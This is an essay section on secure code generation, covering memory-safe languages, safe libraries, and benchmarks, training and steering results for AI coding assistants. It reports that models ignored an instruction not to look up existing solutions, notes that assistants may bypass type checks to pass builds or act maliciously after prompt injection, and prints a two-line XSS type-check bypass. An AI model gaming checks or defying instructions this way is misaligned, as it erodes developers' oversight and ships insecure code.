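Around 2019, Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Kern reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though most existing code was still in C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

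A share can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, and a low share doesn't make a system secure. According to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026), Google fixed 85 flaws in a single Android release in December 2026, including two that could have let attackers run code on a phone without any action by its user.

A comparison per line of code avoids the first problem. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against a historical rate of roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. He calls this a reduction of more than a thousandfold. The Rust figure rests on a single case, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if the Rust code contained 49 more undiscovered vulnerabilities, its rate would be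 10 per million lines, about a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

The one known case, an overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF, came from unsafe Rust. Google fixed it before public release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with zones that programs can't access. The overflow therefore caused a crash, which helped the team find it. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, and Vander Stoep still wants other defences around it.

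Moving to Rust seems to have been less of a burden for Android than one might expect. Google's engineers spend about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and they undo medium and large changes only about a quarter as often. Many of the same people write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though they may use them for different kinds of work. The figures also leave out the work of learning Rust and building support for it.

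### When an assistant writes the code

Kern's argument is about human developers, but supporters of putting safety in the tools expect it to apply to coding assistants too, because a compiler applies the same rules to code whoever wrote it. Models also seem to share the human weakness Kern starts from. *SoK*, a survey of secure code generation (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found that models can recognise a security principle and still fail to follow it in the code they write.

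Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they may also write much more code. A model that handles each risky line correctly 99.99% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting 1,000 such lines all right, but only about a 37% chance with 10,000. Banning the risky operation avoids this problem because ordinary code then contains no such lines.

The ban also stays in force when a team changes models. A team that relies on the model to write secure code has to retest each new version to see how often it writes vulnerable code. A compiler error also suits the way assistants work, because the model can respond to it by trying the safe function. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* reports that some researchers intervene even earlier, steering the model towards secure code as it generates each word.

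*TypePilot* (2025) offers some direct evidence that types help make AI-written code safer. It tested code that models wrote in Scala, a language with strict types. The models could not use a formal verification tool for Scala on their own, so the researchers built a system that leads a model through several steps and has it use Scala's types to rule out unsafe values. The resulting code handled invalid inputs more safely and was better protected against code injection than code from a plain request or from one that asked for security.

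However, a framework helps little if it still allows risky operations. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) found vulnerabilities in AI-written Chrome extensions, even though these have to follow a set framework. No library can supply every protection an application needs, either. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) found that assistants kept data out of SQL commands more consistently than they designed session timeouts, which require reasoning about the whole application.

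The more serious doubt concerns authors who work around the checks. Wang and colleagues show how to do this in two lines:

```ts
let bypass = document.location as unknown as {href: string};
bypass.href = 'javascript:alert("XSS!")';
```

Setting the page's address can run code, so the checker normally forbids it. The first line tells the compiler to treat the address as part of some ordinary object, so the checker no longer recognises it. A determined programmer could also turn an attacker's text into a `TrustedSqlString` by replacing each character with its match from a table of approved characters. Kern says such code is so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. He designed Safe Coding to protect well-intentioned developers from their own mistakes, and does not claim it stops malicious ones.

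A coding assistant doesn't fit neatly into either group. It normally tries to do what the user wants, but it also keeps trying until the build succeeds, and a trick like this one makes the error go away. After a successful prompt injection, it may in effect be a malicious author. The guarantee therefore holds for assistants only with extra precautions. A team can have a linter reject such conversions, and it can store the exception list and build settings where the assistant cannot change them.

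### Organisations without Google's build system

Google keeps its code in one shared repository, compiles all of it with the same tools, and rejects code that does not compile. This lets a small team of experts impose a rule on everyone at once. Few organisations work this way. A typical company has many repositories with different build tools, and any of its teams may be able to switch a check off. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the shared repository, common build, compulsory code review, and a rule that designated people must approve changes to certain files all made adoption easier.

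They reply that a single project can adopt the method without any of this. Google has published its checkers and safe types for JavaScript and TypeScript, so the online shop could add them to its build. Kern notes that in a small repository, a simple text search before each change is merged can be enough. The search might reject any file containing `innerHTML` that isn't on a list of exceptions. This is cruder than a type check and easier to evade, but a team can set it up in an afternoon.

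Organisations need to do even less to use rules built into the browser or the language. A website can turn on Trusted Types whatever build tools it uses, and a Rust project can forbid `unsafe` code throughout a library with one line. This is also a reason to improve the languages. *C++ Safety, In Context*, an article from the programmers' association ACCU, argues that standard C++ should enforce known good practices, because developers now depend on additional tools that only recommend them.

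The reply is convincing for common dangers such as cross-site scripting and memory errors, because safe types or languages already exist for them. It is weaker when a company has its own risky operations, because someone has to design safe replacements for them. It is also weaker for old code, which has to be rewritten. An assistant might now do much of the rewriting that took Google's engineers a year, but people would still have to check that the application works as before.

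A small company can probably get secure tools more easily than the expertise to use them. Google has roughly one security engineer for every few hundred developers, according to *Software Security @Scale*, a Stanford lecture (Kern, 2024). At that ratio, a company with twenty developers may well have none. It can install the checker, but it also needs someone who can tell a justified exception from a dangerous one. If it lets the assistant approve its own exceptions, it is relying on the model for safety again.

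## The case for putting safety in the model

A small company with no security engineer can still afford a coding assistant. If the model writes secure code without being asked, the company gets some of the expertise it lacks and doesn't have to install or maintain separate security tools.

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training coding models, argues that security "must be learned by the agent" because assistants now write more code than people can review. It argues against relying on human review, however, rather than against safer libraries or compilers.

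### What a library cannot do

A safe library protects only the programs that use it, and the assistant often picks the library. In the experiment by Acar and colleagues, the choice of library made a large difference to security. OpenSSF (2025), an industry body for open-source security, quotes a study by Perry and colleagues in which assistants often used libraries that their own documentation describes as insecure.

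A model can also help with old code. Many companies will never rewrite a program in an old language to use safe types, but a model working on that program can still keep a customer's name separate from the SQL command, using whatever the old database library offers.

Some rules are known only to the people who run the business. Suppose the online shop shows each order on a page whose address ends in something like `order=1042`. A customer who changes the number to 1043 should not see a stranger's order, but a warehouse worker perhaps should. The database library would process both requests normally. A model might infer the rule from the rest of the code or prompt the developer for it. Access-control flaws like this were the most common kind in the audit of assistant-built applications that Jha and colleagues cite.

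When a developer asks for `verify=False`, a model can also warn of the danger. If the developer is asking because a test server uses a self-signed certificate, the model can write the few extra lines of code needed to set up the temporary list of trusted authorities that Georgiev and colleagues recommend.

Finally, model improvements spread much faster than HttpClient's name check did. A better model helps with each user's next request, although it doesn't fix code that earlier models wrote. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Endor Labs gave two OpenAI models the same real-world tasks. The share of secure solutions rose from 20.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.1% with GPT-6 Astra.

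### The laboratories' policies

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a target that the company can train models toward and evaluate them against. One of the spec's general principles is to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. When a developer wants to set `verify=False` on a test server, this principle seems to favour a model that warns the developer and then complies over one that refuses.

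OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) describes two kinds of safeguards for a coding model: those in the model, such as training against prompt injection, and those in the product around it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training meant to align the model's behaviour with the values in a published constitution. Anthropic also lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, although it blocks many other cybersecurity uses. When it released Claude Opus 5, it had justified allowing such searches by saying that finding bugs is a core part of secure development and that allowing it helps both professionals and hobbyists produce more secure code (quoted in the newsletter thezvi, *Claude Opus 5*).

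### Standing instructions

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is to change the text it reads. OpenSSF's guide offers sample instructions that a team can adapt for a file such as AGENTS.md. These include sending database commands and data separately, preferring high-level cryptography libraries and never suggesting that certain security features be turned off. The guide advises teams to keep only the relevant instructions, since a model may otherwise write unnecessary or even incorrect code to prevent attacks that cannot happen. After the model answers, the user asks it to find and fix problems in its answer.

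The measured effects vary widely. OpenSSF cites experiments by Tony and colleagues in which two rounds of such self-review cut the density of weaknesses by up to a factor of ten. Telling the model to act as a security expert was the least effective technique they tried, though still better than not mentioning security. In real C and C++ projects, Dilgren and colleagues found that adding a security policy to the prompt improved results by an average of only 1.6 percentage points.

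Models seem to write safer code when the prompt names the security weaknesses most relevant to the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a method in which a model first identifies those weaknesses. With this guidance, 94.4% of the C++ code from a small model, Qwen3-8B, was safe, compared with 14.1% when the prompt named weaknesses at random. In Java, the figures were 95.8% and 66.9%.

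Models do not always follow even explicit instructions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues told models not to look up the existing solution to a programming task. The models looked it up anyway in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs.

### Fine-tuning on secure solutions

Fine-tuning trains a model further on selected examples, so that it writes secure code without being reminded. In *SecPI* (2026), fine-tuning raised the share of secure code on a set of small problems by 22 to 30 percentage points compared with a plain prompt, and by 10 to 16 points compared with a prompt that included a request for security. The gains were modest on BaxBench, a benchmark where models build the whole server side of a web application.

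Good examples are hard to collect because someone has to verify that each one is secure. Wang, Zhao and colleagues start from vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed in real projects. Their system removes the affected feature and prompts a model to write it again, without mentioning security. It then runs ordinary tests and security tests on the result.

The new security tests check whether an attack succeeds, so any defence that stops the attack passes. A test for cross-site scripting, for instance, checks that no script reaches the page. The projects' own human-written tests often required a detail of the original fix, and they wrongly rejected 16.7% of secure solutions. The new tests wrongly rejected 2.8%. Both kinds caught about 98% of vulnerable solutions.

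The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on solutions by a stronger model that had passed both sets of tests. They then tried it on new tasks:

| Tasks | Version | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 in Python | Before | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| | After | 28.0% | 5.9% |
| 82 in JavaScript or TypeScript | Before | 12.2% | 0% |
| | After | 36.6% | 8.5% |

The number of secure Python solutions rose from about 4 to 11, but much of that increase came from more solutions working. The secure share of working Python solutions rose only from about 16% to 21%.

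### Rewarding code that passes security tests

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the better ones more likely. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, used these rewards:

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model submits no change | −1 |
| The change does not fit the existing code | −0.75 |
| The code fails both sets of tests | −0.5 |
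| The code works but is insecure | 0.5 |
| The code works and is secure | 1 |

The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares each reward with the rest of the group:

```text
advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. In a simplified group of four attempts, if two are secure and two work but are insecure, the average is 0.75, so training makes the insecure ones less likely. If one attempt works but is insecure and three fail both sets of tests, the average is −0.25, so training makes the insecure one more likely. The method therefore works best when the model already writes secure solutions fairly often.

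Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on a mixture of tasks that included planning for hidden security risks and writing security tests, because they had found it less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for such risks. When they instead fine-tuned it only on secure solutions, the share of secure results on one set of tasks in existing projects fell from 13.3% to 9.3%, even though more of the code worked. They think the model learned to imitate the features without becoming more aware of the risks.

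The mixture raised the share of newly built web applications that were secure from 18.5% to 32.2%, and reinforcement learning added less than two points. In existing projects, neither stage made a clear difference. On BaxBench, which was kept out of training, the fully trained model gained 6.9 points.

A variant gave better results in existing projects. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a hint about the vulnerability, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. On Python tasks with types of weakness absent from training, the share of secure outputs rose from 7.7% to 19.2%.

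A badly chosen reward can teach a model the wrong behavior. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, use a second model to detect vulnerabilities. They point out that an empty program would always count as safe, so they also reward code that keeps the length and structure of the model's original answer. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) bases the security reward on attacks against the running code instead of a static analysis tool's findings. The reward drops only when an attack produces a real violation, so the tool's false alarms don't lower it.

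### Steering a model's activations

A technique called steering can also make a model write safer code without further training. Each layer of the model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, and steering changes these numbers while the model writes.

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) apply this to cryptography with a method called CrypSteer. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages. The two programs in each pair do the same job but differ in one decision, such as whether to use CBC or ECB mode, or a random or constant key. ECB mode and constant keys are among the mistakes that Egele and colleagues found in Android apps.

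The researchers ran both programs of each pair through a model and subtracted the average activations of the insecure one from those of the secure one. The result is a direction from insecure to secure. These directions differ between kinds of mistake, and some are more than fourteen times as long as others, so the researchers scaled them to equal length before looking for one direction, `v`, that most of them share. While the model writes new code, CrypSteer adds this direction to the activations `h` at one layer:

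```text
new h = h + a * s * v
```

Here `s` is the typical spread of the activations and `a` sets the strength. With `a` at 1, the share of programs containing the secure choice rose by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points in five models. The largest gain was in Llama-3.1-8B, from 62.1% to 77.1%. Setting `a` to −1 cut Llama's share to 33.2%. This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice, but it also means that someone who controls the model could use the direction to weaken code. The gains persisted when the researchers left the kind of mistake being tested out of the pairs used to find the direction.

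The share of programs that were both secure and structurally valid rose less, by 2.32 to 9.67 points. "Valid" here means that the code parses or compiles and makes the required calls, but it may still not do its job. Doubling the steering strength produced more invalid code and lowered the combined score in four of the five models. All five are small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Steering a model this way requires access to its internals, so the online shop could not do it to a commercial assistant.

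### Whether a model can tell that its code is insecure

A model can only warn about its own code, or ask for help with it, if it has some idea when the code may be insecure. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Each model solved 100 Python tasks many times and then estimated the probability that each solution was secure. The researchers tested the solutions, sorted them into ten groups by the model's confidence, and calculated:

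```text
calibration error = sum over groups of
    (group's share of solutions) * |share secure - average confidence|
```

A model that is always 90% confident but right 30% of the time has an error of 0.6. The three models had errors of about 0.46, 0.25 and 0.41, mostly because they were too confident. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence was about 60%, but only about 14% of its solutions were secure.

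These numbers exaggerate the problem. The researchers told the models to assume the code worked, but counted every broken program as insecure. Among working programs alone, the errors fell to 0.29, 0.15 and 0.29.

The models did worse when they had to fix known vulnerabilities in real projects. Only 16.4% of GPT-4o-mini's fixes were secure, and in 83.2% of cases it was at least 80% confident in a fix that failed. A warning triggered by low confidence would therefore have flagged almost none of the failed fixes. Many of the fixes did not build, but among those that did, the calibration error was still about 0.5 for all three models.

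Siddiq and colleagues also had the models repair solutions to the Python tasks that they had rated as probably insecure. At most 2.4% of the repairs succeeded, and two of the models broke almost 70% of the programs that had worked before. No model managed a repair that required replacing a dangerous function. They typically kept the function and added superficial checks. This casts some doubt on the large gains from self-review that OpenSSF cites, because counting weaknesses does not test whether the program still works.

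All three models are far weaker than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the exact figures probably do not apply to them. The researchers attribute the overconfidence to how models learn, so they expect it to persist in stronger models, but they did not test this.

### Failure rates and new versions

The most obvious objection is that training makes a mistake less likely, whereas a compiler can reject it every time. In the Endor Labs test, Claude Code with Fable 5.1 produced working code in 87.2% of tasks but secure code in only 36.9%. Such scores do not measure how often assistants fail in everyday work, because the tasks can be unusually hard. For example, SusVibes, the benchmark behind the Python results for AuraForge, consists of features that human developers first implemented with a vulnerability.

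How fast models are improving is also disputed. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found a known vulnerability in roughly 44% of coding tasks, almost the same as in the company's first report. The best secure score at Endor Labs was 22.9% in April, according to Haynes's *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (2026), so it rose by 14 points in five months. Both findings can be right, because Veracode's figure covers all the models it tested, while the Endor Labs scores are for the best models. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise flaws.

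A new version can also improve in one respect but not in another. Endor Labs' *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* reports that 82.6% of the code worked but only 19.6% was secure, slightly below the 20.1% that the larger Opus 4.7 scored in the same program in April. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 47.9% for GPT-5.5, but Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* warns against treating skill at attacking software as skill at writing it securely.

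Supporters can reply that libraries change too, as PHP developers found when cURL changed `VERIFYHOST`. A laboratory can also run security tests before each release and fix a problem once for everyone. But a change to a library usually affects particular functions, which a team can check, while a new model may behave differently anywhere in the code it writes. Any regression the laboratory's tests miss reaches every user as quickly as an improvement would.

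A model that makes fewer mistakes clearly helps a project with no safe libraries and no checks, but it cannot give the kind of guarantee that Safe Coding gives for SQL.

### Security at the cost of working code

Security measures can also stop code from working. Strong steering had this effect, and analysing risks first slightly reduced the share of working code on BaxBench. Wang, Peng and colleagues found that security hints sometimes made a model prioritise security over the feature.

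Training seems to avoid most of this drawback if it also rewards working code. AuraForge and SecureVibe both increased the shares of working and secure code. The SecureVibe models also scored 2.5 to 4.1 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a general programming benchmark.

But these were fairly small models learning from the solutions of stronger ones, so they may simply have become better programmers. A laboratory's best model has no stronger one to learn from. The laboratory can still train it with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a stronger model, but that stage added little in existing projects. For the strongest models, the better evidence is the gain in security from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The share of working code also rose, from 67.6% to 82.1%, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from security training and how much from greater general ability.

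## Whether AI models repeat the same mistakes

If new models no longer made the mistakes that Amazon's and PayPal's developers made, libraries that prevent those mistakes would be less necessary. Researchers have tested whether models still make them by asking for the kinds of code that human developers often got wrong.

### Twelve security tasks in Java

In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) gave twelve such tasks to an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and to Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta. Nine tasks involve cryptography, such as encrypting data, storing a key or turning a password into a key. The other three use JSSE, the Java TLS library whose lower-level interface skips the host name check unless the programmer asks for it. In these, the model must open a TLS connection (a "socket"), check a host name or validate a certificate.

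The researchers worded each of the 12 tasks in three ways. For each wording, they collected 30 answers from each of the two models under each of 11 conditions, for a total of 23,760 programs. They counted a program as valid if it compiled and used the library the task called for. An analysis tool and one of the researchers then checked the valid programs for 13 known kinds of misuse, including constant keys, insecure encryption modes and faulty certificate checks.

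When the prompt contained only the task, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's contained misuse. The mistakes clustered in certain tasks. Neither model made any in asymmetric encryption or digital signatures, but in six of the twelve tasks, including all three TLS tasks, every valid Llama program contained misuse. Human developers did as badly as Llama on certificates in a study by Acar and colleagues, where none of the working certificate checks was secure.

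GPT-5.5 had the most trouble deriving keys from passwords, storing keys and opening TLS sockets. The other two TLS tasks, checking host names and checking certificates, account for 60 of its 61 invalid programs. Only 68.9% of its host name programs and 64.4% of its certificate programs were valid.

Lu and colleagues point out that the difficult tasks require decisions that the request doesn't mention. For example, a program that safely turns a password into a key needs a random extra value, called a salt, and many repeated calculations. A program with a constant salt compiles and runs just as well. Georgiev and colleagues found the same problem in software written by people, where a missing name check caused no error.

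### What a reminder or reference material changed

In some of the other conditions, the prompt also contained a general instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms. In others, it contained five passages from a collection of documentation, official guides, code examples and descriptions of known mistakes. A search program picked the passages either by matching words or by "dense retrieval", which converts texts into lists of numbers to find those closest in meaning to the task. The table shows the share of valid programs with misuse.

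| Added to the task | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| General security instruction | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Passages found by word matching | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Passages found by dense retrieval (three versions) | 5.6% to 14.2% | 25.8% to 29.5% |
| Passages a researcher chose by hand | 9.1% | 21.5% |
| API documentation only | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Code examples only | 10.5% | 21.4% |
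| Known misuse patterns only | 0% | 29.5% |

The security instruction halved GPT-5.5's misuse even though it contained no facts about Java, so in many cases GPT-5.5 must have been able to write safer code but had not done so. Similarly, the students in Naiakshina and colleagues' study understood password storage but did not think to apply that knowledge. The instruction did little for Llama, which needed reference material. Dense retrieval reduced misuse by 22 to 33 percentage points across the two models. Code examples helped both models more than API documentation did, perhaps because an example contains the decisions that the request leaves out.

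The last row shows no detected misuses in the 1,016 valid programs that GPT-5.5 wrote with the misuse patterns in its prompt. These patterns are 13 short descriptions, each covering a mistake, its consequences and how to avoid it. But the researchers took them from the study that supplied the benchmark and checked the programs against the same list, so GPT-5.5 had in effect been told which mistakes they would look for. The result shows that it can follow precise warnings, but not that it would avoid a mistake nobody had warned it about. It also wrote slightly fewer valid programs with the patterns than with passages from the whole collection.

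A team could put such warnings in AGENTS.md, which is probably worth doing for a library it cannot replace. But if people can describe a mistake in a sentence, the library's authors can often make that mistake impossible, or at least difficult, so that nobody has to find the right warning for each task.

These rates probably overstate how often GPT-5.5 makes such mistakes in ordinary use. The researchers ran it with its reasoning switched off, so it couldn't work through the problem before answering. It also had only one attempt at each program and received no compiler or test output.

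### Earlier Java results and cryptography in Rust

*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 48 tasks, 30 times each, and found API misuse in about 70% of the programs. In 23 of the tasks, every program was faulty.

Misuse probably fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The reported rates, about 70% for GPT-4 and 37% for GPT-5.5, are only roughly comparable because Mousavi and colleagues included tasks on signing in through Google, fingerprint checks and detecting tampered phones, which Lu and colleagues left out.

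Models failed differently when writing cryptographic code in Rust. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder to write programs that encrypt and decrypt data. The prompts named libraries built around a single sound encryption method, so the models did not have to choose a mode as Android developers did. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled, and about 41% of the failures came from calls to functions that do not exist.

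The researchers' own checker flagged 32 of the 56 programs that compiled, or 57%, which is comparable to the Java results. It flagged all 32 for calls such as `unwrap()`, which stop the program when something goes wrong. An attacker might use this to crash a server by sending it a damaged message. Only two programs had a critical flaw. One contained a constant key, and the other reused a nonce, a number that must be different each time a program encrypts something with the same key. Rust's compiler checks the length of a nonce but not whether the program has used it before.

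Most mistakes in Rust caused a compiler error, which an assistant would see and could try to fix, whereas much of the faulty Java code compiled. The evidence for this contrast is thin, partly because the models were older. Elsayed and colleagues also turned off the random variation in the models' answers, so the ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and prompt may have been close copies of one another.

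### The same models with different libraries

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, offer a better comparison because they had the same 32 models write code in five languages. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 small tasks, from prompts that did not mention security. The researchers ran every program, first to see whether it worked and then with an input designed to attack it.

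In some tasks, the program had to check the signature on a token, a piece of signed data that a website might use to recognise a logged-in customer. Of the working Go programs, 73% were vulnerable, as were 71% of those in C and 4% of those in Python. The vulnerable programs checked the signature but accepted any algorithm from the family used for signing. Python's library only reads a token if the code names the algorithm, so almost every Python program named one.

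When the task used YAML, a text format often used for settings, 80% of the working Python programs were vulnerable, compared with none in JavaScript, where the YAML library is safe by default. Some YAML libraries can build arbitrary objects from a file, which may let an attacker run code. The Python tasks came with an import of the unsafe loader from the PyYAML library. About one program in five called `yaml.safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure.

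Some of these categories contain only one or two tasks, and in the Python case the prompt pointed to the unsafe loader. Still, the differences between programs by the same models are large, and they suggest that models, like people, tend to use whatever the library makes easiest.

Better models sometimes avoid an insecure default. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an assistant had to rebuild a Java import service that reads YAML files. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, used the Java YAML library's default loader, which creates objects that the file specifies. The model wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of the feature but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

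### Is security improving?

The strongest evidence against improvement comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that does not mention security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result for the weakness.

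*LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (Veracode, 2026) reports that models passed 56% of these tests on average, compared with 55% in Veracode's first report a year earlier. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the latest models at 68%, which is lower than the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini the previous autumn.

Models avoid some vulnerabilities much more reliably than others. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* found that models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection and 87% of those for weak cryptographic algorithms, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. In log injection, an attacker puts a line break in text that the program records, which adds a false entry to its log. In October 2025, Veracode had found that models were getting better at avoiding SQL injection and weak algorithms but apparently worse at avoiding the other two, and such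 opposite changes can leave the average pass rate flat.

The high score for cryptography does not contradict Lu and colleagues. Veracode tests whether a model picks a sound algorithm, so a program can use AES with a constant key and still pass.

Veracode recommends several of its own products in the press release on these results. Its scanner checks code without running it, so it may flag code that nobody could attack. The company also tests models without the tools an assistant would have. These concerns don't explain why the average has stayed flat, since the method has not changed, but they are a reason to look for independent tests that attack the running code.

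Santos de Moura and colleagues ran such tests on three successive versions from each of seven model families. They confirm Veracode's finding on log injection. The share of working programs vulnerable to it remained close to the maximum in every family, even though a program only has to remove line breaks to prevent it. The share vulnerable to cross-site scripting fell to zero for OpenAI's main models and dropped sharply for Google's and DeepSeek's, but stayed at the maximum for Alibaba's Qwen models.

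Overall, the newest main model in every family wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one did. The researchers concentrate on a different measure, the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that also survive the attack:

```text
gap = share working - share working and secure
```

For OpenAI's models, the gap narrowed from 0.30 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, with all of the improvement coming by GPT-5 in August 2025. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, which used the same tasks, found that the gap narrowed similarly for OpenAI's models and also narrowed for Claude, but did not change significantly for Llama.

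The gap can make progress look smaller than it is. For Google's models, it hardly changed, from about 0.31 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.28 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. For a developer who uses only working code, the improvement was larger, because the share of working programs that were vulnerable fell from about 44% to 30%.

Progress is also uneven. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, did worse than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined closely. In one task, which asked for a program that searches text, several new models introduced a flaw that older ones had avoided. The older models wrote a plain search, while the newer ones let the user supply a regular expression, a flexible search pattern. This added feature makes the code vulnerable, because an attacker can design a pattern that keeps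 the computer busy for a very long time.

### Assistants that reason and run tests

Lu and colleagues and Veracode tested models that could not run the code they wrote. Reasoning seems to help a little in such tests. Veracode found that reasoning models passed 56% of its tests and other models passed 51%. Coding assistants might do much better, because they can also read the project, run the program and correct mistakes.

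Wu and colleagues tested six models as assistants, each with reasoning at its highest setting. They built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. In each task, the assistant had to rewrite a missing function, a missing file or a large part of a project from a description that did not mention security. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of the results worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of results that both worked and were secure, at 25.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 24.7%.

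More work did not lead to more secure code. Fable 5 took the fewest steps of the six models and got the best score, while three others took about twice as many. Extra testing may not improve security if it only checks whether the feature works, as all 33 of Kimi K3's checks did.

As with GPT-5.5 in Java, a reminder helped a lot: adding one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one. The reminder hardly affected how much of the code worked. Even with it, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's results were insecure or broken, so the lack of a reminder explains only part of the problem.

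Assistants scored much higher in other tests. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts at 48 tasks. Asking for secure code raised that only to 87.9%, because more of the code was secure but less of it worked. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning scored 61% on BaxBench, and 82% when the prompt named the flaws to avoid.

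The choice of tasks probably explains much of this spread. Wu and colleagues started from code that had contained a vulnerability, and for most of their tasks they chose cases with large fixes in large projects. Their 25%, the SusVibes scores and the 87% are therefore poor guides to everyday work. Such benchmarks are more useful for comparing models on the same tasks.

### How fast scores are rising

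The Endor Labs test allows such comparisons over several months of 2026. The company gives assistants tasks from real Python projects and counts a result as secure only if it also works. The table combines Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), which covers February to May, with the scores Compagna reported in September. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Assistant | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
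|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
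| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

Security has clearly improved on these tasks. With Claude Code, the share of working code that was secure more than tripled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, so the improvement can't be explained only by more of the code working. The improvement came in jumps. OpenAI's models made no progress over three versions and then gained 14 points with GPT-6 Astra. Small differences mean little because Endor Labs runs each assistant only once on each task.

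The program a model runs in can affect how secure its code is as much as a new version of the model can. In Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, Fable 5 wrote secure code in 29% of tasks when it ran in Cursor and 19% in Claude Code.

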